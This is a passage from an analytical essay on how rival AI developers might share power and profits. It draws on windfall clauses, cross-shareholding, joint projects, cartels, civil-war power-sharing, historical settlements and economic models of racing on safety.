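OpenAI's recent statements make it harder to tell whether the company would act on the promise. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), does not mention it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which it could do without giving up the race. He adds that OpenAI will update its positions as it learns more and will be open about changes to its principles. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm the commitment and explain how it would carry out the promise. A month later, Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*,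 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in late 2026 that each could argue the other should assist it. A trailing developer could make its promise to stop and assist the leader more believable by naming an outside judge and agreeing in advance on what it would receive for stopping.

### Giving away a windfall

A *windfall clause* commits a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020. The threshold might be 1% of the world's annual output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. The company pays nothing until then, so the clause is cheap to sign. If it expects a 1% chance of such profits and promises a fifth of them, the promise costs it on average 0.2% of those profits.

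Most such proposals benefit the public rather than the losing developers. They can still make a settlement between developers easier if a sole winner would cross the threshold but several companies sharing the market would not. In the earlier example of three developers with a 10% risk of disaster, the reservation shares added up to 0.84 of the prize. If a sole winner had to give away a fifth of the prize, the reservation shares would fall to 0.34, 0.196 and 0.124, or 0.66 in total. The surplus from sharing would more than double, from 0.16 to 0.34. A developer that cared as much about the recipients as about its own profits would not lower its reservation share, because it would not see giving as a loss.

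Paying the windfall to rivals instead would make losing less bad for them but, as in Diplomacy, would also give them less reason to join forces against the leader.

OpenAI had something like a windfall clause but dropped it before it paid anything. From 2019, early investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, and anything beyond the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake of about 26% instead. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls the cap's removal an enormous loss, since the caps might eventually have delivered trillions of dollars to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the nonprofit will get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

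The nonprofit's 26% stake is worth more to it than the cap would have been if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if OpenAI wins almost everything. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap. If the company became worth $5 trillion, they could have kept $1 trillion, leaving $4 trillion for the nonprofit, whose stake would be worth only $1.3 trillion. If the company became worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, while its stake would be worth $260 billion. OpenAI gave up the cap when it wanted more investment. The attorneys general consented, but the people who might have benefited from the windfall had no vote.

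Anthropic announced a smaller pledge in October 2026. It is committing 5% of its shares to a fund for the public, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good once earlier pledges by its founders and employees are included. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base, but that stockholders still had to approve the plan and Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund. Shares are better than a promise of distant profits in that the fund can own them before anyone wins, but they do nothing specific for a rival that loses.

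### Owning part of a rival

Rivals can insure themselves against defeat by buying shares in each other. Suppose two equally strong developers each own 20% of the other. The winner will be worth 100 and the loser nothing. Each developer then gets 80 if it wins and 20 if it loses, instead of 100 or nothing.

Cross-holdings also make dangerous shortcuts less attractive. Without them, a developer that could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping safety work would gain on average as long as the added risk of disaster for everyone was below 17%. With 20% cross-holdings, the limit falls to 11%, and with 40%, to 4%. At 50%, each developer owns half of whatever either of them wins, so it has no financial reason to take any added risk.

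When rival developers swap shares, each gives up part of what it would gain by winning in return for part of what its rival would gain. The shares have a market price immediately, and a holder that loses confidence can sell before the race is decided. Company law protects minority owners to some extent, but a 20% stake rarely brings control, so a winner might issue many new shares to friendly investors or move its best technology into another company. The Chinese and American governments could not exchange shares in themselves, and both restrict foreign ownership of sensitive companies.

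Common investors can have a similar but weaker effect. An investor that owns parts of two developers gains little when one takes business from the other, and loses on both investments if their race ends in disaster. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. In early February 2026, OpenAI was seeking up to $60 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft combined, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Amazon was already a large investor in Anthropic, as was Google.

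Economists disagree about whether such investors make companies compete less. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership raised American airfares by 3 to 7% on the average route, but other economists who re-examined the data found little or no effect. Airlines are also an easier case than AI. An investor might accept somewhat lower profits from fares, but an AI company's founders may care more about coming first than about their investors' portfolios, and they often keep special voting rights.

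### One project with several owners

Rivals could build one AI system together instead of dividing the prize among separate systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers forms of this ranging from a joint engineering project to a full merger. If every developer takes part, there are no separately built systems to bargain with each other. If none of them keeps its own laboratory, they also can't upset the agreement by making faster progress elsewhere.

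William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model for an international AI project. The United States was far ahead in satellites in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61% of the investment and the votes. Comsat could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied shares to each country's use of the system and capped each member's votes at 40%.

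The United States therefore gave up control gradually, and its partners got a working satellite network within a few years rather than a claim on future benefits. The partners could enforce the arrangement partly because Intelsat needed their ground stations and telephone traffic. An AI project, however, might no longer need its junior partners once it had a powerful enough model.

Intelsat also did not include the Soviet Union, which set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States kept control of the rockets. When France and Germany wanted it to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it insisted that they not use them to compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by developing the Ariane rocket. In an AI project, the country with the data centres would have similar or greater leverage, since it could seize the computers and the model.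 The other owners would be safer if they held some of the chips themselves and no member could run the system without the rest.

Altman has discussed a merger of this kind. In October 2026, he told employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One would merge the largest AI developers, or at least their research, into a single body that supplies its models to partner countries, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Altman seemed to prefer an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. 新智元 also reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about taking Altman's job and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined both.

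A merger ends the race among its members, but it leaves only one organization able to build the most powerful AI. Whoever runs that organization could use the whole group's resources against its owners. The members would compete for board seats rather than as separate companies, which they might find safer as long as the board can still dismiss the people in charge.

### What patent pools and cartels show

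Competing companies have shared markets and technology many times. In 1856, the leading American sewing machine makers were suing each other over patents that each needed to make a good machine. They agreed to pool their patents and collect fees from anyone who used them. The pool lasted until its last important patent expired in 1877. Each member gave up the chance to shut the others out, but the fees began at once and courts enforced the licences.

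Government pressure can also create a patent pool. During the First World War, the United States pushed the Wright and Curtiss companies and other aircraft makers to license their patents to one another so that they could build enough aircraft. The pool ended in 1975, after the government sued to break it up.

These pools lasted partly because each important member could block the rest, and a patent keeps its legal force even if its owner falls behind. AI developers depend more on trade secrets, chips and skilled people, so a company that falls behind has much less to withhold. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser (2010) found that innovation in sewing machines slowed while the pool existed and recovered after it ended. Supporters of pacing might welcome a similar effect on AI.

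Cartels are closer to an agreement between countries, because in most places their members cannot ask a court to enforce the deal. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed quickly and others survived for decades. Cheating broke up some, but more often cartels failed because new competitors entered the market or members could not agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions changed.

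In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may have destroyed trust, or it may have been more common in cartels that were already failing.

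This fits Powell's account fairly well. A fixed division of the market gives a growing member a reason to demand more, and a formula for revising shares can settle that demand without a fight. An AI agreement could adjust each member's share every few months according to test results, though members would then have a reason to race for better results. The agreement would also need to deal with newcomers, who may start with a copy of last year's best model.

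The record of cartels is biased in ways that are hard to correct. Authorities caught most known cartels or members confessed, so nobody knows how long the others lasted. Prosecution ended many known cartels, but it would matter less for an agreement that governments approved. On the other hand, few cartels have had to survive changes as rapid as those in AI. If capability doubled every three months, it would double 20 times in the five years that an average cartel lasts.

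### Signing before anyone knows who will win

The Center on Long-Term Risk's case for choosing a rule of fairness early applies to all these contracts, because developers may find them easier to sign before one developer has pulled ahead. The political scientist Oran Young, whom the Center quotes, argues that negotiators who do not know the limits of what they could obtain have reason to explore and are less likely to deadlock over the last bit of advantage, even if they miss some possible gains.

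Developers who don't yet know who will win may be more willing to sign a contract, but that does much less to make the winner keep it. In Powell's example, A and B could have agreed on a fair split before they knew which of them would rise, and B could still have broken the agreement afterwards. A sole winner with a decisive lead would find it even easier to break one. In the most extreme of Altman's three scenarios, which he called terrible, a company develops AI that improves itself and uses the resulting economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning it cuts rivals off from the processors they need. A windfall clause or shareholder agreement would do little for those rivals, because any court enforcing it would depend on a government that could no longer compel the winner.

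Some agreements need no enforcement. The Center points out that developers could train their AI systems to follow compatible bargaining rules, and that a developer that abandoned them would hurt itself too. Such agreements could prevent damaging clashes between AI systems, but they do not guarantee a weak party any particular share.

The date of payment matters a great deal in agreements that do need enforcement. A developer that thinks a winner is only 20% likely to honour a promise of 20% of the prize should value that promise at 4% of the prize. An unconditional 5%, received while courts and governments can still make the leader pay, would be worth more. Assets that keep the developer strong, such as chips or current research, would be better still, because it could use them to defend the rest of its share.

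## Power-sharing after civil wars, in dictatorships and among great powers

Governments and rebels who settle a civil war have to share one country, usually without a court that both trust. If the rebels hand in their weapons in return for cabinet seats, they depend on the government to keep its promise. Keeping a region or their own troops lets them defend part of what they won. Political scientists have compared dozens of settlements to find out which terms keep the peace.

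### Four kinds of power to share

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They recorded whether each agreement shared or divided political, territorial, military and economic power, then compared how long peace lasted. The more of these four dimensions an agreement covered, the more likely peace was to last.

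*Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) gives examples of political, territorial, economic and military power-sharing. In Bosnia, the Muslim, Serb and Croat communities share political power through a three-person presidency, and each elects one member. The Philippines shared territorial power in 2014, when it promised a rebel group an autonomous region on the island of Mindanao. The same deal shared economic power by giving the region part of the income from its natural resources. Military power-sharing usually means bringing rebels into the national army, but under the Dayton Accords of 1995 the Bosnian Serbs kept their own forces.

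Sharing several kinds of power may work better than sharing one because parties rarely carry out everything they sign. Of 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996 that shared military power, the parties fully implemented those terms in only half, and peace had better prospects where they did (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*). A group that never gets its promised army posts may still have its region and its revenue. Leaders who give up several kinds of power also anger some of their own followers, so their signatures are better evidence that they want peace. Rwanda was an exception. The Arusha Accords shared power extensively between Hutu and Tutsi, but Hutu extremists wrecked the settlement, and the genocide of 1994 followed.

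Newer data support the main finding only weakly. In *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) collected 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and repeated the analysis in Hartzell and Hoddie's *Crafting Peace*. Each additional kind of power-sharing was associated with a 17% lower risk that conflict would resume within five years, but this estimate is very imprecise. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 40% to an increase of almost 20%. The results were also uneven when they tested each kind separately.

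| Kind of power-sharing | Risk of renewed conflict (1 = same as without it) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | 0.21 | No |
| Commissions and other bodies | 0.36 | Yes |
| Economic | 0.37 | No |
| Political | 1.22 | No |
| Military | 2.32 | No |
| Civil service | 2.81 | No |

Only seats on commissions and similar bodies had a clear effect, and that result may be due to chance. If none of the provisions did anything, six separate tests would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. Fontana and colleagues also left out territorial autonomy, because a region that governs itself does not make joint decisions with its former enemy. Their study therefore does not fully test the original claim.

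### Guarantees from outside

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. The parties to civil wars often tried to negotiate, holding formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars studied. Nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

Walter argues that a commitment problem makes civil wars hard to settle. After a war between two states, each can keep an army behind its own border, but the parties to a civil war have to merge their armies. A party that has disarmed can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack, so it may reject a disarmament plan that carries even a 5% risk of annihilation. In 1977, Robert Mugabe, then a rebel leader in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat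 in parliament than win a parliamentary majority and leave Smith the army.

An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. Settlements succeeded in all six wars where an outside power promised this protection. Of the other 35 wars, 33 ended in a decisive victory. Walter argues that a guarantor needs its own reasons to care, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as soldiers stationed where the fighters hand in their weapons.

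The record of six successes out of six is weaker than it looks. Walter counts a very large foreign army as a guarantee if it brought peace, so her definition partly builds in success. She also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although heavy fighting returned within two years and the war went on until 1990. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* discusses whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992 with United Nations observers but no foreign army to enforce the terms.

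Strong terms within a peace agreement seem able to replace some of the outside force behind it. When Sudan's government made peace with southern rebels in 1972, the only outside guarantee was a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But the south got its own government and tax revenue, and northerners and southerners each made up half of the army's southern command. The peace lasted 11 years. Lebanon's 1958 agreement offered little more than a cabinet with two members from each side, and it needed 14,000 American troops to back it.

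### Sharing, dividing or limiting power

Researchers do not agree on what counts as power-sharing. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that one study found nine cases after civil wars since 1945, while two others covering much the same wars found 53 and more than 30. One influential dataset treats Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as a model case because its 1960 constitution, which guarantees Turkish Cypriots a large share of power, is technically still in force. But the island has been split since 1974, and Turkish Cypriots take no part in the government under that constitution.

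The same dataset distinguishes three types. *Inclusive* power-sharing gives every group a place in the central government. *Dispersive* power-sharing gives groups separate domains, such as autonomous regions. *Constraining* power-sharing limits what anyone in office can do, for example through independent courts and guarantees of civil liberties. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) used global data on the outbreak and return of civil war and found that only the constraining type made war less likely. The paper suggests that this type works by protecting ordinary people and minorities from the government, which gives them less reason to rebel, whereas the other two types mainly protect leaders.

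Related work on whether democracies survive found instead that, after civil wars, inclusive arrangements helped and dispersive ones did harm. But when Sambanis reran that analysis with a different list of civil wars, the estimates changed drastically, and he found substantial support for the view that regional autonomy makes renewed war less likely. The results depend too much on which conflicts count as civil wars to be a good basis for choosing between the types.

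Sambanis also describes research with Nils-Christian Bormann and Mark Toukan, which found that autonomy after a civil war was more likely to end in renewed fighting if outsiders had supported the rebels in that war. Rebels who can call on a foreign sponsor may keep asking for more, and the government has less reason to believe they will stop. The same could happen in a settlement between AI companies if a government backed one of them.

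### The case against fixed shares

The political scientists Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild think these deals often make matters worse. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* quotes their description of power-sharing as an "impediment to peace" (Rothchild and Roeder 2005). They argue that fixed shares entrench the divisions that caused the war. If a deal reserves some seats and money for Serbs and some for Croats, politicians gain nothing by appealing to both groups. In Bosnia, the Dayton Accords reserved some offices for the three main groups, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discriminatory.

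Groups can also use their share of power as leverage in the next dispute. A party with a veto can paralyse the government until it gets more power, and a region with its own parliament and police has much of what it needs to secede. Hoddie describes such crises escalating in two ways, as groups demand more power and as they move from speeches to boycotts and mass protests.

Rothchild and Roeder would rather divide power between institutions than between groups, much as the American constitution does, and keep many decisions out of the government's hands. As of 2014, no country had tried this after a civil war. A rebel commander might not give up his army in return for an independent supreme court. The objection to fixed shares seems stronger for a settlement meant to last for generations than for one that only has to get enemies through the first dangerous years.

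### Which wars get a deal

Simple comparisons of peace with and without power-sharing can mislead, because governments and rebels do not sign agreements at random. If exhausted enemies are the most willing to share power, peace might have lasted anyway, and the statistics exaggerate the benefits of sharing. The statistics understate those benefits if mediators insist on power-sharing mainly in the worst conflicts. Sambanis thinks studies comparing countries cannot establish cause and effect, because nobody has found a suitable factor that affects whether countries share power but has no other link to war.

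A partial remedy is to compare each agreement with equally dangerous situations that led to no agreement. Rauh and Mueller (2023) do this by forecasting violence in the months before each agreement and using other periods with the same forecasts as a control group. The negotiators may still have known things that the forecasts didn't account for. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* tries to correct for the possibility that the threat of war causes governments to share power, and finds that sharing power secures peace on average.

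A constitution may promise groups a share of power that they never receive. Bormann et al. suggest that formal power-sharing rules reduce the risk of civil war mostly when they lead politicians to actually share power. Even when the signatories honour a deal, it does not bind anyone else. In *Peace for our time*, Ottmann finds that power-sharing does not reduce violence by armed groups left out of the settlement.

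Together, these studies make it fairly likely that power-sharing helps former enemies keep the peace, but they do not show how much it helps or which kind is best.

### How allies restrain a dictator

Dictators share power too, since none can rule alone. But their allies have no independent court to protect them, and a dictator can use his office to become stronger than they are. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2009) modelled this relationship. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) summarises the problem as one in which a dictator can take power from his supporters because they cannot see everything he does and he cannot commit to stopping.

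A simplified example with invented numbers shows the two things allies need. A ruler has 60 of a prize worth 100, and his allies have 40. He can try to take another 20 from them in secret, perhaps by putting loyal officers in key posts. If the allies rebel, the fighting destroys 20 and the winner takes the remaining 80. The allies have a 40% chance of winning, so rebellion is worth 32 to them. They would therefore keep the peace with a share of 40 but rebel if it fell to 20.

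Suppose the allies notice a grab with probability *q*. The ruler expects 80(1 − 0.4*q*) from attempting one, compared with the 60 he already has, so he holds back only if *q* is above 62.5%. Even allies who are willing to rebel therefore cannot restrain him if they would miss a grab half the time.

A successful power grab makes the next one safer for the ruler. If the loyal officers cut the allies' chance of winning to 20%, rebellion is worth only 16, so the allies would rather keep the 20 they have left, even if they can see exactly what the ruler is doing. By repeating such grabs, he can become a personal autocrat with nothing to fear from them. Allies who foresee this may rebel on mere suspicion, so even a ruler who took nothing can fall to a coup.

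Insiders often overthrow dictators. Coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers Svolik counted between 1945 and 2002, according to Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026). Svolik later found that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence. These figures show that the threat of rebellion is real, but not whether poor information explains it.

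Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that ruling councils, parties and legislatures can help a dictatorship last by making it easier for the ruler's allies to see what he is doing. If he has to meet them regularly and account for his actions, they are less likely to miss a power grab or suspect one that isn't happening. These meetings don't help allies who have become too weak to rebel.

### Cabinet posts in Africa

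Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi (2015) identified the ethnicity of cabinet ministers in 15 African countries since independence. They found that ruling coalitions were large and that ethnic groups held posts, including the most powerful ministries, roughly in proportion to their share of the population. The leader's own group got more than its proportional share but far less than the whole cabinet, although many people assume that African autocrats give everything to their own ethnic group.

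They explain this by two dangers a leader faces. Groups outside the government can start a revolution, and ministers inside it can stage a coup. A larger group is more dangerous to exclude, so its members can demand more posts. In a related study of about 40 African countries, Leonardo Arriola (2009) found that leaders who enlarged their cabinets were less likely to lose power in a coup.

Egorov and Sonin cite similar work to argue that "winner-take-all" misleadingly describes many dictatorships, where power is usually balanced between factions that cannot defeat each other. But a cabinet seat may bring less power than it seems to if the president's relatives command the guards. Sambanis also reports research in which power-sharing was most likely when a ruling group and its main rival were about equally strong. When the ruling group was weak and its rival strong, the rulers were more likely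 to exclude and repress the rival.

### Rome's Second Triumvirate

Four historical settlements show in more detail how strong the parties were, what danger they shared, who guaranteed the deal and how it ended. The oldest and least successful began in 43 BC, when the Roman commanders Antony, Octavian and Lepidus agreed to rule together for five years and divided the western provinces among themselves. Each had an army, and none could safely fight the other two. Brutus and Cassius, who had killed Julius Caesar the year before, held the east and threatened all three.

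Nobody outside the agreement could enforce it. The three tried to bind themselves by drawing up a joint list of people to kill, and each gave up somebody the others expected him to protect. Octavian abandoned the orator Cicero, Antony an uncle and Lepidus a brother. (The uncle and the brother escaped.)

Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius in 42 BC and soon took most of Lepidus's provinces. In 40 BC they nearly went to war with each other, but their soldiers, many of whom had served together under Caesar, pressed them to make peace. Antony took the east and married Octavian's sister. When Lepidus tried to claim Sicily in 36 BC, his troops deserted to Octavian and he lost his remaining power. Antony and Octavian stayed allied for about four more years, until Octavian went to war against Antony and won sole power.

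The theory of self-enforcing coalitions would predict most of this, since two unequal partners should not last once a third has gone. It would not predict that Antony and Octavian would take so long to fight. They were closely matched, lived at opposite ends of the Mediterranean and had other wars to deal with. Their separate territories and the distance between them delayed the fight for a time, but each still wanted the rest.

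### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia defeated Napoleon and then had to agree on what each would get. At the Congress of Vienna, Russia wanted Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France, which they had just beaten, to resist these demands. Prussia settled for about two-fifths of Saxony. Any state that asked for too much could expect the others to combine against it.

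Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed in November 1815 to hold regular meetings, and France joined them in 1818. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. Russia had the largest army and Britain the strongest navy, but no member could defeat all the others combined. All five feared another general war, and Russia, Austria and Prussia also feared revolution at home. No outside power guaranteed the arrangement, so the members had to rely on their own armies and on a promise by the original four to fight France together if it tried to expand again.

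The regular meetings let each government learn what the others wanted before anyone moved troops. The dictator's allies in Svolik's account lack this kind of information. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the five powers negotiated in London, made it a neutral state and took none of its territory. But they shared power only with each other. Poles and Italians had no say, and Austrian troops put down a revolution in Naples in 1821.

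No two of the five fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia over the Ottoman Empire. By then, the revolutions of 1848 had shaken several governments, and most of the leaders who remembered Napoleon's wars were gone. Prussia later fought both Austria and France to unite Germany. The great powers kept holding conferences until 1914, but they succeeded less often in restraining each other.

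Historians still argue about how much the Concert achieved. Paul Schroeder (1994) thinks that statesmen had learned to follow different rules, while others think exhaustion and a rough balance of power would have kept the peace anyway. The Belgian settlement is some evidence for Schroeder, since France could have taken more and wanted to.

### Colombia's National Front

From the late 1940s, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil war known as La Violencia, which killed around 200,000 people. Neither party could govern against the other's armed supporters. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power in 1953 and began building his own political movement, which threatened both parties.

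In 1956 and 1957, the two party leaders met in Spain and agreed that each party would get half of all political posts, whatever the election results, and that the presidency would alternate between the parties every four years. They eventually set the arrangement to last 16 years. Each party could tolerate a term without the presidency because it could expect to get it back at the next election.

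The deal is one of only two in Walter's study that succeeded without a guarantee from a foreign power. She attributes its success to how the parties had fought. Small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, the national army stayed largely out of it, and the parties had no organised forces of their own to disband. They could buy the loyalty of the generals instead, so neither party had to go through a period when the other could destroy it.

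The National Front ended on schedule with an open presidential election in 1974, and the two parties did not go back to war. But keeping everyone else out of office contributed to other conflicts. Rojas narrowly lost the 1970 presidential election, which many of his supporters believed the government had stolen, and some of them helped found the guerrilla group M-19. Another group, the FARC, began fighting in 1964 and did not make peace until 2016. Colombia fits Ottmann's finding well, because the agreement ended the violence between the signatories but did little to stop violence by other groups.

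### Lebanon's pacts of 1943 and 1989

Lebanon's first pact was an unwritten bargain between Christian and Muslim leaders who both wanted independence from France. The Christians gave up French protection and the Muslims gave up the idea of joining Syria. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and the post of speaker was soon reserved by custom for a Shia Muslim. Parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslims, in line with the 1932 census, which had found a small Christian majority.

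France soon left Lebanon, so Christians and Muslims no longer faced a common danger. The Muslim population grew faster than the Christian one, but the power-sharing ratio stayed the same, and no government has dared to hold another census. American troops helped restore order after a short civil war in 1958. A much longer war began in 1975, when disputes over the country's Palestinian armed groups added to the quarrel over how to share power, and it killed perhaps 150,000 people.

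Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989 divided the seats in parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. Fontana and colleagues quote a clause that ends religious quotas for most public jobs but splits the top ones equally between the two groups. The quota for top jobs has survived, and the wider plan to end sectarian politics has made little progress, much as Rothchild and Roeder would expect.

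Syria guaranteed the agreement with an army that was already in the country. It had an interest, enough force and visible resolve, so it met all of Walter's conditions. It also used its position to control Lebanese politics until mass protests and foreign pressure forced its troops out in 2005. The other militias had disbanded after the war, but Hezbollah kept its weapons. In 2008, Hezbollah seized western Beirut for a few days, and a new agreement gave it and its allies enough cabinet seats to block major decisions, even though the formal shares agreed at Taif had not changed.

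### What AI developers have and lack

AI developers could share power without the dangerous period of disarmament that ruins many civil-war settlements. A company that agreed to slow down would keep its researchers, chips and unreleased models, so it could start again if a rival cheated. It would be more like a state behind its own border than a faction that has disarmed. But a deal that made developers hand their computing power to a joint project would leave them vulnerable to cheating, which is the problem Walter identified in civil wars.

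Several developers also rent much of their computing power, so they resemble Colombia's parties, which did not control the main fighting force. Suppliers could enforce a settlement by agreeing to limit every customer equally, and developers would not have to trust each other. But Google and SpaceXAI rent out chips and also build AI, so neither would be as neutral as a hired general.

AI companies have no territory and little that could take its place. A company with a new model can win customers anywhere within weeks, so a promise to stay out of one another's markets protects none of them for long. The United States and China have territory and armies, and a settlement between them would resemble the Concert of Europe more than a peace deal between a government and rebels.

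Only some of the rivals could rely on an outside guarantor to enforce an agreement. The American government is strong enough to enforce one among American companies, and it has a strong interest in the outcome. That interest is also a danger, because the government might want to control the most powerful AI itself, as Syria wanted to control Lebanon. The American and Chinese governments have no guarantor above them, though inspections like those in arms-control treaties might partly make up for that.

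Developers cannot see each other's unreleased models, so they probably notice even less than a dictator's allies do. Regular meetings and inspections could help, but only while other developers could still act on what they found. Once one developer had a decisive lead, its rivals would be like the allies who saw everything and stayed quiet.

Rival AI developers share the risk that AI escapes human control. The Roman commanders shared an enemy until they defeated him, and the Colombian parties shared opposition to a general who fell from power before their agreement took effect. The danger from AI may last longer than either, but a developer that believed it had made its own systems safe would lose this reason to cooperate while the others still had it.

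Stable relative strength is the hardest condition to meet. For 16 years, Colombia's two parties stayed close enough in strength for equal shares to make sense. Lebanon's six-to-five ratio took about three decades to become intolerable. A ratio based on the capability of AI models could be out of date in a few months. Companies that release open-weight models might also never have signed the agreement, just as the guerrillas in Colombia had not.

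## How a shared risk of disaster changes the race

In the earlier bargaining examples, racing added a fixed 10% risk of a disaster that left everyone with nothing. Real developers can partly control that risk, because each decides how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. Economists who have modelled the combined effect of these choices disagree about whether fear of a common disaster makes rivals slow down. The answer depends largely on what a developer expects its rivals to do if it slows down first.

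### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later research on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

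A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *e* = 0 they do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The second team does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without being overtaken. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader builds an AI with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

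The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

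The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for their average payoffs, which *Racing to the precipice* does not write out. With enmity of 1 and full information, two teams would each get 0.29 on average, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. Five teams would each get 0.07 instead of 0.2.

Information about rivals makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety may decide the result. But each team in this race chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot see a rival slow down and then do the same. Being able to do that is the main reason to want information in a real race.

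### Racing and pacing

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh report this exchange at the start of their first paper on AI races, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their second, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without outside enforcement.

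Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The *hazard*, written λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive. A hazard of 0.02 a year means about a 2% chance of disaster in a year.

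Three more symbols describe profits:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows when the firm races and its rival stands still.
- β is the rate at which a firm's profit shrinks when its rival races and the firm stands still. It is smaller than α, so when both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β.
- *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which firms mark down future profits.

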